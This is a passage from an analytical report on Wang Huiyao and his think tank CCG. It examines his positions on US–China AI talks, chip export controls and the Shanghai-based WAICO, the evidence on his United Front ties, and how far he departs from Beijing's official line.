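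Some Americans also worry about what China would want in return. The Carnegie Endowment sees a case for talks but rejects any "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would relax export controls in exchange for Chinese safety commitments. Wang opposes technology restrictions and supports AI talks, sometimes in the same article, but he does not propose such a deal or make either a condition of the other.

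### WAICO and the spread of Chinese norms

On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that China had proposed the year before. The Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) records that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended. According to CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), the signatories are countries of the Global South (loosely, the developing world), and WAICO is headquartered in Shanghai.

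Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, sees WAICO as part of a Cold War-like contest between the United States and China, partly over who sets the world's norms for AI. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, written before the signing, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) discuss earlier Chinese initiatives, including a plan to help other countries build AI capacity. They argue that as Beijing's approach to regulation spreads, Chinese companies will find it easier to export their models, while American companies will face higher costs and more political trouble.

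That is a good reason for Washington to be wary, but a weaker one for other governments. A government in Africa or Southeast Asia may not mind if Chinese models become easier to buy, and American companies also gain when other countries adopt rules that suit them. Anyone objecting more generally would have to show that the Chinese rules are bad, for instance because they make censorship easier or leave dangerous models untested.

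Public comments by Wang on WAICO are hard to find, so it is unknown whether he supports it. He has defended other China-led organisations. In *China-led SCO is a critical salve* (September 2025), he argued that the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group of mostly Asian states, does not seek to replace the United Nations and that such bodies reinforce the principles of the UN Charter. In June 2026 he warned that if the United States withdraws from global governance and others treat China's contributions as threats, nobody will be left to do the work. Neither argument answers Wong and Fedasiuk, because an organisation can respect the UN Charter and still write technical rules that favour Chinese companies.

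In the same June column, Wang wrote that a system which excludes either power "will be unstable." WAICO has begun without the United States, so even if Washington stayed away by choice, the organisation cannot yet provide the joint US–China rules he called for in 2024.

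## How he is received abroad and how independent he is

Most foreign criticism of Wang is about who he is, and very little is about chips or AI talks. Critics and hosts tend not to separate the questions of whether he has links to the Communist Party, whether he can disagree with it in public, and whether his arguments are sound. These questions can have different answers, since neither party ties nor independence determines whether someone is right about export controls.

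### His links to the party

The dispute is about the United Front Work Department, which manages the Communist Party's relations with influential people and groups outside the party, at home and abroad. The dispute reached Washington in May 2018, after the Wilson Center, a think tank there, invited Wang to join a panel on Chinese influence operations. Marco Rubio, then a senator and the chair of a congressional commission on China, wrote to the center asking it to disclose Wang's affiliation with the department. Wang never confirmed that he would attend. He visited the Council on Foreign Relations, the Heritage Foundation and the Asia Society instead, and spoke at the Wilson Center by video in 2020.

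Rubio's request was modest, since people listening to a discussion of Chinese influence would want to know whether a panellist had advised the department responsible for much of it. Two days after the date of the panel, the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, published *The Curious Case of Mr. Wang and the United Front*, an essay on Wang's party ties by Jonas Parello-Plesner, one of its senior fellows. That September the same institute held an event with Wang on US–China trade.

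Two years later, Alex Joske put the case in a wider setting in a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). His summary, *The party speaks for you* (2020), describes a network of party and state agencies that co-opt representatives of business, science, religion and ethnic minorities, and then claim to speak for those groups. Joske wrote that the party's role in this is "often covert or deceptive", and he warned diplomats against treating it as ordinary publicity work. In the full report he recorded that Wang had been on an advisory board of the department. ASPI is itself government funded, as The Wire China's *Alex Joske on China's Influence Operations* (2020) mentions. Its funding is relevant, as CCG's is, but it doesn't make Joske wrong about committee memberships.

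Wang gave his fullest public reply in the 2025 interview with The Wire China. Asked why foreigners should see him as independent, he said the charge "was not substantiated" and traced it to the Western Returned Scholars Association (WRSA), a body for Chinese who studied abroad, where he had held a "social post" as a vice president and founded the chamber of commerce. The association is more than 110 years old, older than the Communist Party, and he put its membership at 300,000. It helps returning students settle down, start businesses and even find a spouse. He said it "just happens to be" under the United Front Work Department, because every government organisation in China has to have a party position, and that this doesn't stop people from doing their own work.

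The interviewer then pointed out that, according to an archived version of Wang's website, he had also sat on an expert advisory committee for the department itself. Wang agreed, but said that he had advised on how to help returnees, that this was not wrong, and that it had lasted "three, four years, that's all." He no longer holds any position in the WRSA or advises any united front organisation, and he is not a party member.

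So Wang accepts that the links existed but disputes what they mean. He has a point about the WRSA, which was hardly a secret. Carleton University in Canada lists his posts at CCG and the WRSA side by side on its page *Henry Wang*. Helping graduates find work when they come home is also normal for an association.

But he mentioned only the WRSA until the interviewer raised the advisory committee, a much more direct link to the department. He also did not mention that he had been a director of the China Overseas Friendship Association, a name that one of the department's bureaus uses with outsiders. His not being a party member is also weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because the department exists to work with non-members.

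The WRSA's part in founding CCG is harder to settle. In 2015 CCG named a WRSA committee as one of its two initiators. The USC U.S.-China Institute's *Western Returned Scholars Association delegation visits USCI* also credits the association with creating CCG, though the institute may have repeated what its visitors told it. In March 2023 CCG denied that the WRSA had founded, run or financed it. It said it had named the association incorrectly, to cope with the strict legal requirements for private think tanks, and that staff had wanted to mention their "most plausible link" to an organisation with more than a century of history.

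This explanation is believable, because a private think tank in China needs an official sponsor to stay registered, and a connection with a respected old association could well have helped. But if it is true, CCG published a false account of its origins because doing so was useful. The correction was useful too, as it came in the same month that American critics attacked CCG's partnership with the news company Semafor. Without documents from 2008, neither statement is strong evidence of how CCG began.

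*Whispering advice, roaring praises*, a 2024 report by the German research institute MERICS, classed CCG as private and "without official governmental affiliation." CCG's defenders can fairly cite this, but the classification concerns who owns and runs the think tank. MERICS also listed CCG's main tasks, the first of which was promoting Beijing's official narratives abroad. It noted possible links to the United Front Work Department and to the party's International Liaison Department, which deals with foreign political parties, and that Wang had stayed on the WRSA's council until 2021, 13 years after CCG was founded. MERICS thought CCG was probably "more closely entwined with party-state structures than it wants to let on." CCG responded in a statement that it was neither a government nor a party body.

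### Whether he can depart from Beijing's line

Wang told The Wire China that the government doesn't really stop CCG from doing anything. He also said the party in power governs every organisation in China, and that being non-governmental "doesn't mean we are anti-government."

Chinese rules leave him less room than this suggests. Since 2017 every private think tank has had to answer to a supervising body as well as to the Ministry of Civil Affairs, which registers it. MERICS explains that the supervisor reviews personnel, seminars, exchanges with foreigners and "ideological and political work." Wang cites hiring and events to show that CCG is free, but the supervisor reviews both. It may rarely object, but a think tank that loses its supervisor can lose its registration. In 2019 the authorities forced the closure of the Unirule Institute of Economics, a well-regarded private think tank that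 had pressed for market reforms since 1993.

Unirule had regularly ranked as influential in the University of Pennsylvania's index of think tanks, but this evidently did not protect it. CCG advertises its own place in the 2020 edition, which ranked it 64th in the world and among the fifty "best independent think tanks."

Wu (2025), in *Think Tanks in China's Foreign Policymaking*, describes Chinese foreign policy institutes as having "guided autonomy", meaning that they have little political autonomy but can supply background on other countries and recommend specific policies. An Indian study, CSEP's *Chinese Think Tanks in the Xi Jinping Era*, similarly treats them as part of a one-party state's effort to govern better and win influence abroad. Some evidence for this view comes from a seminar CCG itself held in October 2023, where Chinese scholars complained about the approvals they needed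 to travel or meet foreigners, and said that having to promote official messages made it harder to convince anyone.

The best test of Wang Huiyao's independence is to compare what he says about technology with what Chinese officials say. Two official texts from 2026 are useful for this. *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* (2026) appeared in People's Daily on 4 June under Zhong Sheng, a pen name that the party newspaper uses for its views on foreign affairs. The other is the foreign minister Wang Yi's statement of 23 October, as Xinhua reported it. A comparable statement on AI that year by Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, is hard to find.

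| Subject | Wang Huiyao | Official line in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US–China talks on AI | Wants them, including between the presidents | People's Daily welcomes the agreement to hold them |
| Common rules | Asked for international norms and standards in 2024 | Wang Yi wants rules that apply globally |
| Decoupling | Opposes it, mainly as bad for both economies | People's Daily opposes it as contrary to the "objective laws" of technology |
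| American chip controls | Expects them to slow China only briefly | People's Daily puts them down to zero-sum thinking in Washington |
| American security concerns | Accepts that they will persist in certain sectors | People's Daily does not acknowledge any as legitimate |
| Who is ahead | Called the United States dominant in AI in 2025 | People's Daily stresses China's AI patents and open models |
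| Dangers | Names an AI arms race, weapons and misuse | People's Daily warns of an "AI iron curtain"; Wang Yi wants AI kept under human control |

Wang agrees with the official line on almost every question that either government would have to decide. Even his argument from comparative advantage has an official counterpart, since People's Daily calls for the two countries to use their "comparative strengths" in AI. He differs mainly in tone. People's Daily writes of "suppression and containment" and of China's right to development, while Wang usually appeals to what Americans stand to gain.

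He differs substantively from Beijing only in accepting American security concerns. If Beijing agreed to his proposed standing body for naming sensitive sectors, it would concede that some American restrictions are legitimate. But Beijing has little to object to until he includes advanced chips among those sectors.

Beijing may also find such differences useful. MERICS, using the war in Ukraine as its example, offers three ways to read a Chinese scholar who seems to depart from the official position. The scholar may be showing courage, the state may be tolerating the dissent because it helps abroad, or the state may have arranged it to make a friendly speaker more credible. MERICS thinks the third is more likely when the statement is in a foreign language or on a foreign platform, which describes nearly everything Wang publishes in English. It also suggests that CCG lets Beijing try out ideas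 on foreigners without committing itself, and Wang's standing body could be one of those ideas.

This reading leaves him no way to show independence, because it treats his agreement with Beijing as repeating its message and his disagreement as prearranged. A fairer test would be whether he has faced consequences for something he said in China to Chinese readers.

### Attacks from nationalists at home

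Chinese nationalists have attacked Wang or his think tank, CCG, at least three times. In 2020 the Ministry of Justice published draft rules that would have given foreigners new ways to become permanent residents of China. Wang had argued for easier residency for years, and nationalists online called him a traitor for supporting the scheme. In 2021 scholars at a CCG event criticised China's propaganda abroad, partly because it mirrored the propaganda at home. Nationalists attacked the scholars and CCG, and posts about the event began to disappear. In October 2025 nationalists attacked CCG again after it praised a new visa for young science and technology graduates from abroad.

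These attacks suggest that Wang does not simply tell every Chinese audience what it wants to hear. He kept arguing for openness to foreigners after it had made him a target. The 2025 visa bears directly on technology, because China wants foreign researchers for the same reasons America does. He advises both Beijing and Washington to let talented people in.

But on residency and the visa he was defending the government's own proposals. The nationalists who abused him were attacking official policy, so he could take the abuse without opposing anyone in power. At most, the residency case suggests that he can press for a policy before the government adopts it, which fits Wu's description of think tanks that recommend specific measures.

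The 2021 event is better evidence of independence, because the speakers were criticising something the state was doing. But their complaint was about how China presents itself to the world, and a loyal official who wanted the propaganda to work better could have said the same. The missing posts also count against Wang's statement that CCG's events are free of censorship, though he may have meant only that nobody cuts CCG's own recordings. None of the three disputes was about AI rules or China's export controls, so they don't show whether he could criticise Beijing on either.

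### Where he speaks

Wang has found audiences abroad despite the dispute over his links. In 2019 he spoke at CSIS in Washington and discussed China's effect on the world economy on a Brookings podcast. He has sat on the steering committee of the Paris Peace Forum and been a fellow at Harvard and Brookings. According to MERICS, CCG often gets privileged access to European officials in Brussels, and it stayed visible there throughout the pandemic through an exchange programme between European and Chinese think tanks. MERICS thinks Europeans should keep meeting CCG because such channels are useful in a conflict, as long as the Europeans know whom they are talking to.

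Wang also goes to the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political leaders and security officials, where CCG has organised its own roundtable. He told The Wire China that quite a few German and other Western experts there said that if China could make low-cost chips and solar panels, "let it be." This is a rare report of foreigners agreeing with him about chips, but he named none of them. Someone who welcomes cheap chips for cars and appliances, as a German carmaker might, may have no view on the advanced AI chips that Washington restricts.

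In 2019 Wang took part in the Munk Debates, a Canadian series in which the audience votes before and after each debate. He and Kishore Mahbubani, a former Singaporean diplomat, argued against the motion that China is a threat to the liberal international order. H. R. McMaster, who had been Trump's national security adviser, and Michael Pillsbury of the Hudson Institute argued for it. About three-quarters of the audience supported the motion in both votes, so Wang's side changed few minds overall. The motion was too broad for the vote to show what the audience thought of export controls.

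The partnership with Semafor drew more criticism than any of these appearances. In March 2023 Semafor, then a new American company, announced a programme called China and Global Business, with events in New York and Beijing. Its Chinese partners were CCG and an association affiliated with the foreign ministry. Justin Smith, Semafor's chief executive, wrote that he was not "under the illusion" that such groups operate independently of the party. He explained that Chinese law required a local organisation to handle the administration, and that Semafor would pay CCG to do it. Corporate sponsors would cover the costs, and neither the Chinese partners nor the government would contribute money.

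These terms answer the suspicion that CCG was buying coverage, because CCG received the money rather than paying it. Sara Fischer and Bethany Allen-Ebrahimian of Axios, another American news company, raised an objection that the terms don't address. They wrote that Beijing strongly influences what party-linked groups say and do, and that Semafor had not explained how it would tell its audiences about CCG's affiliation. Like Rubio, they were concerned with disclosure, which an organiser can provide with a sentence in the programme.

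Other critics went further. *Influential DC media outlet teams up with think tank* (2023), an article on the partisan American website BizPac Review, said CCG was linked to "an intelligence service" run by the Communist Party, citing intelligence experts and a congressional commission. Joske does connect the united front system with covert activity and technology transfer, but the system covers dozens of agencies and much of its work is open. Wang advised one of these agencies on returning students, which is not evidence that he or CCG collects intelligence.

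### Who answers his technology arguments

Few people abroad respond to what Wang says about technology. The interviewer for The Wire China came closest, putting it to Wang that China had used open markets to export its surplus production and that decoupling was a way of correcting the mistake. Wang replied that the charge of overcapacity was a Western narrative. He said that more than 100 companies had made electric cars in China and that fierce competition had left only a dozen. This answers the claim that subsidies keep every Chinese carmaker in business, but not the worry about factories abroad. The interviewer did not follow up on Wang's brief remark about AI chips.

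The specialists whose work best tests Wang's view of chips, such as McGuire, were advising Washington rather than replying to him. This is partly because he has published so little on chips that an expert would have to work out most of his argument for him before criticising it. His hosts also tend to invite him to discuss trade, globalisation and the world order, where he has much more to say.

The argument over his party ties takes up some of the attention that might have gone to the merits of his views. Those ties are a good reason for caution about claims that rest on his word, such as what Americans have told him in private or what Beijing would accept in a deal. But they don't help decide whether export controls speed up Chinese chipmaking, which anyone can investigate from factory output, equipment sales and chip performance.
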